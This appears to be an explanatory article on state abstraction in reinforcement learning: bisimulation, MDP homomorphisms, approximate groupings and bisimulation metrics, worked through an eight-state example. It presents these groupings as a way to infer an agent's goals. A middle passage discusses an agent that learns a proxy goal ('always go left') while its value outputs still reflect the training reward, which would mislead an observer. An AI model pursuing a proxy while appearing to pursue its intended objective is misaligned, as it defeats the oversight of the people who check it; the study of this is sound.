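# Grouping an agent's states by value as a way to learn its goals

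## What does it mean to group an agent's states by value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. In each situation, the agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new situation. Over many rounds, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Almost every situation it meets is new in some detail, so a capable agent has to treat many different situations as the same. A state abstraction, or grouping, divides situations into classes whose members the agent treats alike. Grouping by value means putting two situations in the same class when the agent can expect the same amount of future reward from both.

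Researchers first studied groupings as a way to save computation, but they may also be clues to what an agent is trying to achieve. If an agent ignores a difference between two situations, that difference probably does not matter to its goal.

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. On a grid N cells wide and M cells long, the agent could keep track of N × M positions. But its sideways position doesn't affect the best action or the expected reward, so M classes are enough, one for each row. Someone who knew nothing about the exit, but found that the agent tracks only its forward position, could make a decent guess at its goal. If the agent's job were to touch the left-hand wall instead, it would need to track its sideways position. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable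 Environments* (2019) describes a grouping that sorts views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper. This grouping would suit a dishwashing robot but not a decorator, who would need to know about the wallpaper.

This inference is only probable, because an agent may ignore the wallpaper for reasons unrelated to its goals. Its camera may see no colour, or every room in training may have had the same wallpaper. The agent may also keep registering the wallpaper when none of its goals depend on it, because nothing in training removed that information.

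### States, rewards and values

The standard model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a) giving a number for each state and action, and a discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1. A state here is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix the odds of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. Where that fails, as Abel points out, one can usually repair the model by counting the last few steps as part of the state. (Many real agents see only part of their situation, a camera image for instance, and a more general model covers them.)

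A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One policy is better than another if it brings in a larger discounted sum of rewards. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives the usual definition, which comes to this when written out term by term:

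V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ], starting in s and following π

E is the expected value, the average over all possible random outcomes. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expected sum when the agent first takes action a in state s, even if π would have chosen another action, and then follows π.

An asterisk marks the values for an agent that acts optimally. Two equations tie them together:

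Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever it leads (the sum Σ runs over all possible next states s′), and a state is worth as much as its best action. Putting the first equation into the second gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

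V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, describes the part in brackets as a one-step backup, since it carries the values of later states back by one step. Although V* appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. One way to find it is value iteration, which starts with a guess of 0 for every state, computes the right-hand side, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats until the values stop changing.

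### Eight states worked through

An example task has eight states, two actions (left and right) and a discount factor of 0.9. Six of the states are rooms that give a reward once and then lead to End, where the reward is always 0. Red and Blue differ only in colour. Mirror is Red with left and right swapped. Small and Nine give smaller rewards than Red, and Change gives 10 for going left but also 3 for going right. The remaining state, Hall, gives no reward itself. Going left from Hall leads to Red, and going right leads straight to End.

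| State | Reward for left, right | Leads to | Q* for left | Q* for right | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10, 0 | End | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Blue | 10, 0 | End | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mirror | 0, 10 | End | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Small | 4, 0 | End | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nine | 9, 0 | End | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Change | 10, 3 | End | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Hall | 0, 0 | Red (left), End (right) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| End | 0, 0 | End | 0 | 0 | 0 |

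Value iteration finds these values in two rounds. In the first round, the guess for every later state is still 0, so each room's value is its larger reward and Hall's value is 0. The second round uses Red's value of 10 to update Hall. Going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so Hall's value becomes 9. A third round changes nothing. End's value is 0 because that is the only solution to V = 0 + 0.9 V.

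Four rooms have the value 10, although they do not all give rewards in the same way. Hall and Nine match in both action values, even though Nine gives a reward of 9 immediately and Hall gives none but leads to a room that gives 10. Whether such pairs count as the same depends on whether one compares rewards, values or best actions. The match between Hall and Nine also depends on the discount factor. At 0.8 Hall would be worth 8 and match no other room, and at 0.4 it would be worth 4 and match Small. So a grouping by value mixes some information about how heavily the agent discounts the future with information about what it is rewarded for.

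V* assumes that the agent acts optimally, which an agent early in training does not do. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every state can expect 5 in Red but 6.5 in Change, where even the wrong side gives some reward. It can expect 4.5 in Nine but only 2.25 in Hall, where it has to guess right twice to get any reward. Red and Change are equal in V*, as are Nine and Hall, but the states in each pair have different values for this agent, even though the task is the same.

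### Four things "the agent's grouping" can mean

The phrase "grouping an agent's states by value" is ambiguous. One can compute a grouping from the task and its reward function without looking at any agent. For example, the transition rule and the rewards are enough to establish that Red and Blue are interchangeable and that V* is 10 in four rooms. This grouping describes what an agent pursuing exactly that reward could ignore without getting less of it, but not whether any actual agent does ignore it.

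An observer can also group states by the agent's value outputs. Many agents contain a part that estimates V or Q, and the observer can feed it each state in turn and group those that get the same number. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) notes that when an agent's value estimates are constant over whole regions of the state space, the states in each region form a group, even if no one intended to group them. A neural network's estimates are seldom exactly equal. It might give 9.97 for Red and 10.02 for Blue, so the observer has to decide how close two values must be to count as the same. The outputs may also describe the agent's current policy, in which case even a perfectly accurate estimator inside the coin-tossing agent would give Red and Change different values. Some agents have no value outputs to read. Abel distinguishes methods that learn a policy directly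 from those that estimate action values or build a model of the environment.

States can also be grouped by the network's internal activity. Between input and output, a neural network turns each state into long lists of numbers, and two states may produce nearly the same list or very different ones. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) studies groupings of this kind. They can differ from groupings based on the network's outputs. For example, a network can give Red and Blue the same value but still encode the colour of the walls in its middle layers, and discard it only at the last step. In that case the agent can tell the rooms apart but does not use the difference when it estimates their value.

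An observer can also group states by the agent's behaviour, putting two states together if the agent does the same thing in both. This requires no access to the agent's internals, but the grouping is coarse. If the agent has two actions and always makes the same choice in a given state, there can be at most two classes. An optimal agent goes right in Mirror and left in Red, Blue, Small, Nine, Change and Hall (in End the choice makes no difference), so this grouping puts a room worth 4 with rooms worth 10. A finer record, such as how often a partly random agent picks each action, would separate more states.

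Only the grouping computed from the task starts from a known reward. The others are based on the agent's value outputs, internal activity or behaviour, and are meant to help infer a goal that nobody has written down. If the agent's own grouping matches the one computed from the training reward, this is some evidence that the agent pursues that reward, though other rewards may produce the same classes. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the agent may pursue something else or may just have learned badly.

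### The training objective and its proxies

Treating a goal as a reward function assumes the reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Abel assumes the hypothesis is valid in order to develop the theory, but notes that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment.

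Even if the hypothesis holds, the training objective may differ from the goal that best explains the agent's behaviour. The training objective is what the reward function used in training rewards, and the developers can look it up in their own code. An observer infers the goal afterwards by finding a reward function under which the agent's choices, in training and outside it, come as close as possible to optimal. More than one reward function always fits equally well, since doubling every reward, for instance, changes no choice.

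The usual worry is that the agent has learned a proxy, something that goes together with reward in training but may not elsewhere. Suppose training covers every state except Mirror. Going left is then always optimal, because left is the best action in Hall and the five remaining rooms, and End gives no reward whatever the agent does. An agent that always goes left will collect exactly as much reward in training as one that seeks out the side with the higher reward, so no training score can distinguish them. But in Mirror, the first gets 0 and the second gets 10.

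The two agents' values can differ even where their behaviour does not. Suppose one agent's goal is simply to go left, with a reward of 1 for every left move in any state but End. Each of the six rooms is then worth 1, and Hall is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Red and Small, which were worth 10 and 4 under the training objective, are now in the same group. Hall and Nine, which were both worth 9, are now in different groups. An observer who could read these values off the agents might therefore tell them apart before either had seen Mirror, which is most of the appeal of looking at groupings.

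However, developers normally fit the value-estimating part of an agent to the rewards given in training, so that part can assign 10 to Red and 4 to Small even if the part that chooses actions always goes left. The value outputs would then reflect the training objective while the behaviour followed the proxy, and an observer who looked only at the value outputs would wrongly conclude that the agent was pursuing the training objective. Experiments on trained agents are needed to show how often this happens.

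### Where the idea comes from

In 1960 John Kemeny and Laurie Snell described lumpable Markov chains, which are random processes, without actions or rewards, whose states can be merged so that the merged process is still Markov. Around 1980 computer scientists studying interacting programs arrived at bisimulation, a relation between systems that can match each other's every move. *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) shows that researchers in modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) and set theory reached the same notion at roughly the same time. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) extended the idea to decision processes. It adapted an algorithm for shrinking finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, and proved that an exact solution of the shrunken process yields an exact solution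 of the original. Dean and Givan wanted to reduce the computation needed for planning, so they started with a given reward and derived the grouping from it. Inferring a goal from a grouping means reasoning in the opposite direction. In 2003 Givan, Dean and Matthew Greig compared several competing definitions of equivalent states and, as *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports, judged bisimulation the most appropriate.

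## When do two states count as the same?

Bisimulation is the strictest of the usual tests for treating two states as the same. Every action must bring the same reward in both states and lead to the same classes of states with the same probabilities. A looser test is usually enough if the only aim is for an agent to act well, and researchers have proposed several. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the proposals into five kinds (an MDP is a Markov decision process). Looser tests discard more of what the reward function determines, so an observer who wants to infer a goal from a grouping needs to know which test produced it.

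### Five exact groupings

Each kind of grouping has a condition that any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same class must meet. Abel gives the formulas, which run from finest to coarsest:

1. Same rewards and transitions (bisimulation): for every action a, r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a), and the total probability of landing in any given class is the same from s₁ as from s₂.
2. Same Q under every policy: Q^π(s₁, a) = Q^π(s₂, a) for every action a and every policy π.
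3. Same Q*: Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.
4. Same best action with the same value: the same action has the largest Q* in both states, and V*(s₁) = V*(s₂).
5. Same best action: π*(s₁) = π*(s₂), where π* is an optimal policy.

Any grouping that meets one of these conditions also meets all the later ones, by Li and colleagues' ordering theorem, which Abel restates. Most of the steps are easy to see. For example, two states with the same Q* for every action must have the same best action and the same value. The step from bisimulation to Q under every policy holds only for policies that act the same way in all states of the same class. Suppose two corridors differ only in that one leads to Red and the other to Blue. They are bisimilar, but a policy that goes left in Red and right in Blue would make the first corridor worth more than the second.

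In the eight-state example, the first two conditions give the same classes. They would give different classes if Red gave a reward of 10 for going right as well as for going left. Going left from Hall would then be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under any policy, the same as going left in Nine. Hall and Nine would have the same Q under every policy, but they would not be bisimilar, because their immediate rewards differ.

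### Value alone, and mirror images

Grouping by V* alone is not on the list. It is coarser than the fourth condition, which also requires the same best action, so it can group states that require different actions. Red and Mirror, for example, are both worth 10 but require opposite actions, so an agent that always made the same choice in both would get nothing in one of them. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, notes more generally that equal optimal values do not guarantee any relation between the optimal policies. A solution to the smaller problem may then not help with the original.

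Ravindran's own proposal, the MDP homomorphism, can put Red and Mirror together because it also records how to translate between their actions. It consists of a map f, which sends each state to a state of a smaller process, and for each state s a map g_s, which relabels the actions available there. With a bar over everything that belongs to the smaller process, the two conditions are:

r̄(f(s), g_s(a)) = r(s, a)

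P̄(c | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(s′ | s, a), summed over all states s′ with f(s′) = c

In the example, a single state of the smaller process can stand for Red, Blue and Mirror, with two actions called "rewarded side" and "other side". The relabelling turns left into "rewarded side" in Red and Blue, and right into "rewarded side" in Mirror. Rosas gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. If every action must keep its name, the definition reduces to bisimulation.

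Ravindran proved that every state-action pair has the same Q* as its image in the smaller process. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the action values are the rewards, which match by the first condition. If the values match with m steps left, the second condition makes them match with m + 1. So an optimal policy for the smaller process, translated back through the relabelling, is optimal in the original.

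The table applies all seven tests to the eight states. It merges as many states as each test allows and breaks the tie in End in favor of left.

| Two states match if they have | Classes with more than one state | Number of classes | What the grouping discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rewards and transitions | Red and Blue | 7 | The colour of the room |
| Same Q under every policy | Red and Blue | 7 | Nothing further in this task |
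| Same Q* | Red and Blue; Hall and Nine | 6 | Whether the reward comes now or later |
| Same best action and value | Red, Blue and Change; Hall and Nine | 5 | Also what the worse action would bring |
| Same best action | All except Mirror | 2 | How much the best action brings |
| Same V* | Red, Blue, Change and Mirror; Hall and Nine | 4 | Which action is best |
| Same rewards and transitions after relabelling (homomorphism) | Red, Blue and Mirror | 6 | Which side is which |

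The Q* grouping and the homomorphism both leave six classes, but neither is a coarser version of the other. Q* joins Hall and Nine, which have different rewards, and separates Red from Mirror. The homomorphism separates Hall from Nine and joins Red and Mirror. An observer therefore has to look at which states an agent groups together, as well as how many classes remain.

### Planning with merged states

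To plan with a grouping, one builds a smaller decision process whose states are the classes. Each class's rewards and transitions are weighted averages over its members. One then solves the smaller process and uses the resulting policy in the original. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that this policy is always optimal in the original for the first four of the five groupings. The fifth, which groups states by best action alone, can give a worse policy.

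Merging states that share a best action can make the planner choose the wrong action in states that lead to them. Suppose a world consists of Red, Small, End and a new state, Fork. Going right from Fork gives no reward and leads to Red, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going left gives a reward of 1 and leads to Small, so it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Left is the best action in Red and Small (and, by the tie rule, in End), so all three go into one class, while Fork forms its own. In the merged process, both actions lead from Fork to the same class, but left gives 1 more reward, so the planner goes left and gets 4.6 instead of 9.

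Abel nevertheless lists the loss for this grouping as zero. That can be right only for the best policy the grouping can express, which here is "right in Fork, left everywhere else". Planning in the merged process does not find that policy.

Walsh and colleagues found a similar pattern for Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its estimate of Q after every step, using the latest reward and its estimate for the next state. With the first three groupings, the estimates settle on values that give an optimal policy. When states are grouped by best action and value, the estimates may never settle unless the agent's behaviour is fixed, but the resulting policy is still optimal. When states are grouped by best action alone, the algorithm can settle on a suboptimal policy.

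Their example world shows what the coarser groupings leave out. The agent moves about a small grid, and it can also change a colour or advance a counter, each of which takes d possible values. Changing the colour is never the best action, but it loses more reward for some colours than for others. The Q* grouping must therefore track the colour, because the colour affects how much reward a bad action would lose. Grouping by best action and value needs only the agent's position, and grouping by best action needs only one of the two coordinates. None of the three needs the counter. So a grouping by best action can leave out the colour even though the agent would lose reward by changing it.

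Jong and Stone (2005) proposed grouping states by best action to discover, from policies learned in one task, which features of a state are irrelevant, and then ignoring those features in similar tasks.

### Nearly the same

Exact matches are rare. Abel generated a random world of 100 states and found no two with identical Q*, so an exact grouping would have merged nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relaxed the condition. Two states may share a class if their Q* differs by at most ε (epsilon) for every action. With all rewards between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal in the merged process then falls short of the true optimum, in any state, by at most

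2ε / (1 − γ)²

Merging shifts each action value by at most ε/(1 − γ). A worse action can look better by that amount while the best action looks worse by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent can repeat the mistake at every step, so the discounted sum of the losses can reach 2ε/(1 − γ)².

This guarantee is useful only when ε is very small. With γ = 0.9, (1 − γ)² is 0.01 and the bound is 200ε. An agent can collect at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so no policy can fall short by more than 10. Once ε reaches 0.05, which is only half a percent of the possible range of values, the bound is at least 10 and adds no information. With γ = 0.99, the bound stops being informative once ε reaches 0.005.

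Bisimulation is the stricter test when matches are exact, but the corresponding bound for approximate bisimulation, where rewards and transition probabilities may differ by up to ε, is looser still. Abel and colleagues give it as 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³ for a world of N states. For eight states and γ = 0.9, this is 14,600ε, so the bound rules nothing out once ε reaches about 0.0007.

These are worst cases, and the actual loss can be far smaller. With the rewards in the eight-state example divided by 10 to fit the range from 0 to 1, Red and Nine differ by 0.1 in the value of going left. The bound for merging them is 20, but merging them loses no value, because left is best in both. In Abel's experiments, the loss depended heavily on the task. In Taxi, a standard test world in which the agent picks up and drops off passengers, merging caused no loss until ε reached about 0.025, and then performance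 collapsed. Once a class combines states that the agent must tell apart to reach the goal, the agent gets no reward. In the random world the decline was gradual, since many policies there are nearly as good as the best one.

Approximate matching also may not give a unique grouping of an agent's states. State A may be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are further apart, so the classes depend on which states one merges first. Abel avoids this by dividing the range of values into buckets of width d and merging two states only if they fall into the same bucket for every action. This gives a single grouping and keeps the same bound with d in place of ε, but it can produce up to 2^k times as many classes as the smallest approximate grouping, where k is the number of actions. The bucket edges are also arbitrary. If a network gives 9.97 for Red and 10.02 for Blue, an edge at 10 puts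 them in different buckets, however wide the buckets are.

### Good values, bad predictions

A grouping can be good enough for choosing actions and still mislead an agent that learns through it. Abel demonstrated this with R-Max, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its world as it goes. R-Max assigns the highest possible reward to any action it has not yet tried often enough, so it tries everything. Normally, it is guaranteed with high probability to make only a limited number of mistakes.

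Abel's counterexample is a chain of three states, here called Start, Middle and Goal. The agent can go left, go right or stay put. Staying put earns a reward of 0.001 in Start and Middle, and the maximum reward in Goal. On a scale where Goal is worth 1, going right is worth about 0.90 in Start and 0.95 in Middle, and each of the other two actions also has similar values in both states. An approximate Q* grouping with ε = 0.1 can therefore merge Start and Middle. The merge preserves the optimal policy because going right is the best action in both states.

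R-Max, however, receives only the merged class as its state. While no action has a higher estimated value than the others, it takes left, right and stay in turn. Going left from Start has no effect, going right leads to Middle, and staying put keeps the agent in Middle. Then left takes it back to Start and the cycle repeats. The agent never goes right twice in a row, so it never reaches Goal. Once it has tried each action often enough, its model assigns zero probability to reaching Goal from the merged class. The highest reward left in the model is the 0.001 for staying put, so R-Max chooses that action indefinitely.

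A planner that knew the chain would not have this problem. If it gave Start and Middle equal weight, going right in its merged process would lead to Goal half the time, so it would go right. R-Max went right only from Start, so Start got all the weight in its estimate of that action. Abel proved that, in general, solving a merged process with fixed weights differs from learning through the same classes, because the time a learner spends in each state of a class changes with its policy.

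Abel's counterexample uses an approximate grouping, but even exact Q* classes can be bad models of what happens next. Suppose Hall and Nine are merged with equal weights. Going left from the merged class gives an average reward of 4.5 and leads to Red half the time and to End otherwise. Its value is 4.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10) = 9, which is correct for both states. But the predicted rewards and transitions are wrong for both, because going left from Nine always gives 9 and leads to End, while going left from Hall always gives 0 and leads to Red. The grouping also depends on the reward function. If the reward in Red fell to 2, Hall would be worth 1.8 and Nine would still be worth 9. An agent that kept only its Q* classes could act perfectly well in its original task, but it couldn't work out what to do if the rewards changed.

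### Soft groupings

All the groupings so far put each state in exactly one class. A soft grouping can spread a state over several classes, with a probability of 0.7 for one and 0.3 for another, say. Abel traces the idea to early work by Singh and colleagues. Rosas extends it to pairs of states and actions, which gives a soft version of the homomorphism, and chooses the grouping with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how far one can compress information for a given amount of error. The method looks for the grouping that minimises

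I(class; state) + λ I(action label; state and action, given the class) + β × average distortion

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much we learn about something from its label. Distortion measures how much a state-action pair differs from the pair that represents it, both in reward and in the states that follow. Measuring it requires a distance between states, which the next section covers. A larger β (beta) gives a finer grouping, and λ (lambda) sets the weight given to information about actions.

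Rosas also proved that the error in the resulting values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the agent still is from solving the merged problem, and the second measures the error caused by merging. This suggests that the agent should start learning with a coarse grouping and refine it once the first term has shrunk to the size of the second.

Rosas compared these soft groupings with the exact ones in three small test worlds. Bisimulation merged nothing in any of them. In Taxi, which has 3,006 pairs of states and actions, a homomorphism kept a third of the pairs, and the soft grouping kept the equivalent of 16% at the first point where its policy was optimal. In Four Rooms, a navigation task, the homomorphism kept 95% and the soft grouping 32%. The soft groupings are smaller because they allow errors in value that don't change the best policy, so, like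 grouping by best action, they discard some information about the reward function. They compress mostly the states in Four Rooms and mostly the actions in Taxi.

In a further experiment, Rosas examined what the soft classes represented. The task was to keep a ring of two to seven computers running by rebooting one at a time. A computer was more likely to fail if its neighbours were down. On average, the class labels carried about 1.2 bits of information about the pattern of failures among neighbouring computers and about 1 bit about how many computers had failed. Someone who saw only these classes could reasonably guess that the task involved broken computers. But Rosas computed the classes from the known rewards and transitions, not from a trained agent.

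## How is the distance between two states measured?

Exact bisimulation is sensitive to very small changes. If going left in Blue gave a reward of 9.999 instead of 10, Blue would no longer be bisimilar to Red. A corridor leading to Red and one leading to Blue would then also fall into different classes, as would any states leading to those corridors. The new grouping would separate Red from Blue just as completely as it separates Red from End, where there is no reward.

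Small changes in the transition probabilities can also stop two states from being bisimilar. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup first presented in 2004, gives an example with four states and one action. Only the state v can give a reward, and two others, s and t, each lead to v with some probability. If v's reward is 0, all four states are bisimilar. If it is even slightly above 0, v is not bisimilar to any other state, and s and t are bisimilar only if their probabilities of reaching v are exactly equal. People usually estimate these probabilities from data, so the two will almost never match exactly.

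Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance, the bisimulation metric. It is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it grows smoothly as their rewards and transitions differ more. With the altered reward, Red and Blue are 0.001 apart and the two corridors are 0.0009 apart. The distance is the same in both directions, and going through a third state never gives a shorter total.

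### The recursive formula

Two states are far apart if some action brings different rewards in them or leads to next states that are themselves far apart:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

Here P(· | s, a) is the probability distribution over next states, and W_d is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) uses this form. The 2004 version scales all rewards to between 0 and 1 and weights each of the two terms.

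The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move between states, and how far, to turn one list of probabilities into another. Moving an amount p from state u to state v adds p × d(u, v) to a total, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. Suppose one corridor leads to Red or End with probability 0.5 each, and another leads to Nine with probability 0.6 and to End with probability 0.4. Red is 1 away from Nine, and End is 9 away from Nine and 10 away from Red. The smallest total comes from moving all of Red's 0.5 to Nine, which adds 0.5, and moving 0.1 from End to Nine, which adds 0.9, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.4. Moving 0.4 from Red to End, 0.1 from Red to Nine and 0.5 from End to Nine would produce the same probabilities, but the total would be 8.6. If neither corridor gives a reward and the choice of action makes no difference in either, the corridors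 are 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 apart.

When every action has only one possible outcome, as in the eight-state example, there is only one way to move the probability, so the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states. All six rooms lead to End, so the distance between two rooms is their largest difference in reward for the same action. The distance is 6 between Red and Small, 3 between Red and Change, and 10 between Red and Mirror.

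### Why the calculation settles on one answer

The formula has d on both sides, like the Bellman equation, and can be solved the same way, by starting with a distance of 0 for every pair and recalculating the distances in rounds. After the first round, the distance between Hall and Nine is 9, because going left earns a reward of 9 from Nine and none from Hall. The distance between Red and End is 10. In the second round, the distance between Hall and Nine becomes 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, because going left leads from Hall to Red and from Nine to End. The distances stay the same in a third round.

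To see why this always works, take two guesses, d and d′, that differ by at most m for any pair of states. Every plan moves a total probability of at most 1, so its cost under d differs from its cost under d′ by at most m. The minimum cost over all plans also differs by at most m, which *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* proves for a wider family of distances. The reward terms are the same for both guesses, and the formula multiplies the Wasserstein term by γ. After one round, the guesses therefore differ by at most γm, since taking the largest result over the actions cannot increase the difference.

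Each round thus shrinks the disagreement by a factor of γ. The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one solution, as Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*. Tao, Xu and You (2025) proved in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* that after n rounds starting from zero, the result is too low by at most γⁿR/(1 − γ), where R is the largest difference in reward. If R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.01 after 88 rounds.

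Without discounting (γ = 1), the formula doesn't always determine a single distance. If the task had a second copy of End, the formula for the distance between the two copies would reduce to d = d, which any number satisfies. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the distance as the outcome of a game. A challenger picks an action that exposes a difference in reward between the two states. A matcher then pairs up the possible next states to keep the two futures alike, and play continues from the resulting pair. The distance is the total difference in reward when both play as well as they can. This definition always gives a single distance, although it can be infinite.

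### Close states have similar values

The main guarantee is that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof follows value iteration and the distance calculation side by side, with Vₙ and dₙ as their results after n rounds. V₀ and d₀ are both zero, so the claim holds at the start. The next step is to assume that it holds after n rounds for every pair of states.

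1. In the next round, each state's value is the largest, over all actions, of the reward plus γ times the average of Vₙ over the next states. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference for a single action, so it is enough to compare s and t one action at a time.
2. For a given action, the difference is at most |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| plus γ times the gap between the two averages of Vₙ.
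3. Take the cheapest plan for turning s's next-state probabilities into t's. Moving an amount p from u to v changes the average of Vₙ by p × (Vₙ(v) − Vₙ(u)). By assumption, the size of this change is at most p × dₙ(u, v), which is what the move costs.
4. Adding up all the moves, the gap between the averages is at most the cost of the plan, which is the Wasserstein distance under dₙ.
5. The difference in value after round n + 1 is therefore at most the largest, over all actions, of the reward difference plus γ times that Wasserstein distance. This is dₙ₊₁(s, t).

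The claim therefore holds after every round and, in the limit, for V* and d. In the corridor example, the two values are 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86. They differ by 0.36, which is less than the distance of 1.26.

The guarantee extends to groups of states. Ferns and colleagues formed classes by picking a few seed states and gathering every state within ε of each seed. In their weighted version, the optimal value of a class differs from that of any member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), divided by the weight on rewards. Tao and colleagues showed that if each state instead takes on the rewards and transitions of a representative within ε of it, the error in the unweighted version is at most ε/(1 − γ).

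### States of equal value can be far apart

The converse is false, since Hall and Nine are both worth 9 but are 18 apart. In the game, the challenger goes left. Nine's reward is 9 higher than Hall's, and on the next step Red's is 10 higher than End's. These differences cancel in the values because Nine is ahead now and Hall is ahead later by the same discounted amount. The metric adds the sizes of the discounted differences regardless of which state is ahead, which gives 9 + 9 = 18.

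| Pair | Gap in V* | Distance over all actions | Distance under an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and Nine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red and Small | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Red and Change | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Red and Mirror | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hall and Nine | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Hall and End | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hall and Mirror | 1 | 10 | 19 |

Hall's nearest neighbour is End, which is worth nothing, even though Nine is worth exactly as much as Hall. Clusters based on this distance would reflect when rewards arrive and which actions bring them. They would not group the states by value, even approximately.

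Red and Mirror are also far apart, in their case because the formula compares left with left and right with right. Castro gives a similar pair of states with equal values and opposite best actions, and shows that raising the rewards can make the distance between them arbitrarily large.

The lax bisimulation metric, which is the distance version of an MDP homomorphism, removes this effect. As Zurek and colleagues describe it, the challenger may act in either state and the matcher may answer with any action in the other. The distance between Red and Mirror falls to 0. The distance between Hall and Nine falls from 18 to 9, because the matcher can answer "left in Nine" with "right in Hall", which avoids the second difference. Red and Change stay 3 apart, since no action in Red gives a reward close to 3.

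### The distance for one agent's policy

Both metrics so far take the worst case over all actions, including actions that no sensible agent would choose. Red and Change are 3 apart only because of what going right would bring, and an optimal agent goes left in both. Castro therefore proposed an on-policy metric, which counts only what happens under a given policy π:

d^π(s, t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ W(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

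Here r^π(s) is the average reward the agent gets in s when it follows π, P^π(· | s) gives the probabilities of its next state, and W uses d^π as the distance between individual states. This definition doesn't take a maximum over actions, and two states can be close even if they call for different actions. The value guarantee becomes |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t), and the same proof works without its first step.

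Once the policy is fixed, the agent and its world form a Markov chain. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) showed in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* that the distance between two states is then, up to a constant factor, the expected discounted sum of the differences in reward between two copies of the chain, one started in each state. The copies' random events are coordinated to keep their rewards as similar as possible, without knowledge of future events.

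For an optimal agent, Red and Mirror are at distance 0, because the agent collects 10 in both and then moves to End. Red and Change are also at distance 0. Hall and Nine are still 18 apart, because the agent goes left in both and the rewards arrive at different times. So even the on-policy metric does not group states by value alone.

The distance for an optimal agent can be larger than the original distance. Hall and Mirror are 10 apart under the original metric, which considers all actions but compares the two states only when the same action is taken in both. They are 19 apart for an optimal agent, which goes left in Hall, receiving no reward and then 10, and right in Mirror, receiving 10 and then nothing.

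The distances also change with the agent. For the agent that tosses a coin in every state, Red and Mirror are still at distance 0, but Red and Change are 1.5 apart and Hall and Nine are 6.75 apart. For the agent that always goes left, Red and Mirror are 10 apart, and Mirror and End are now at distance 0 because the agent never collects the reward in Mirror.

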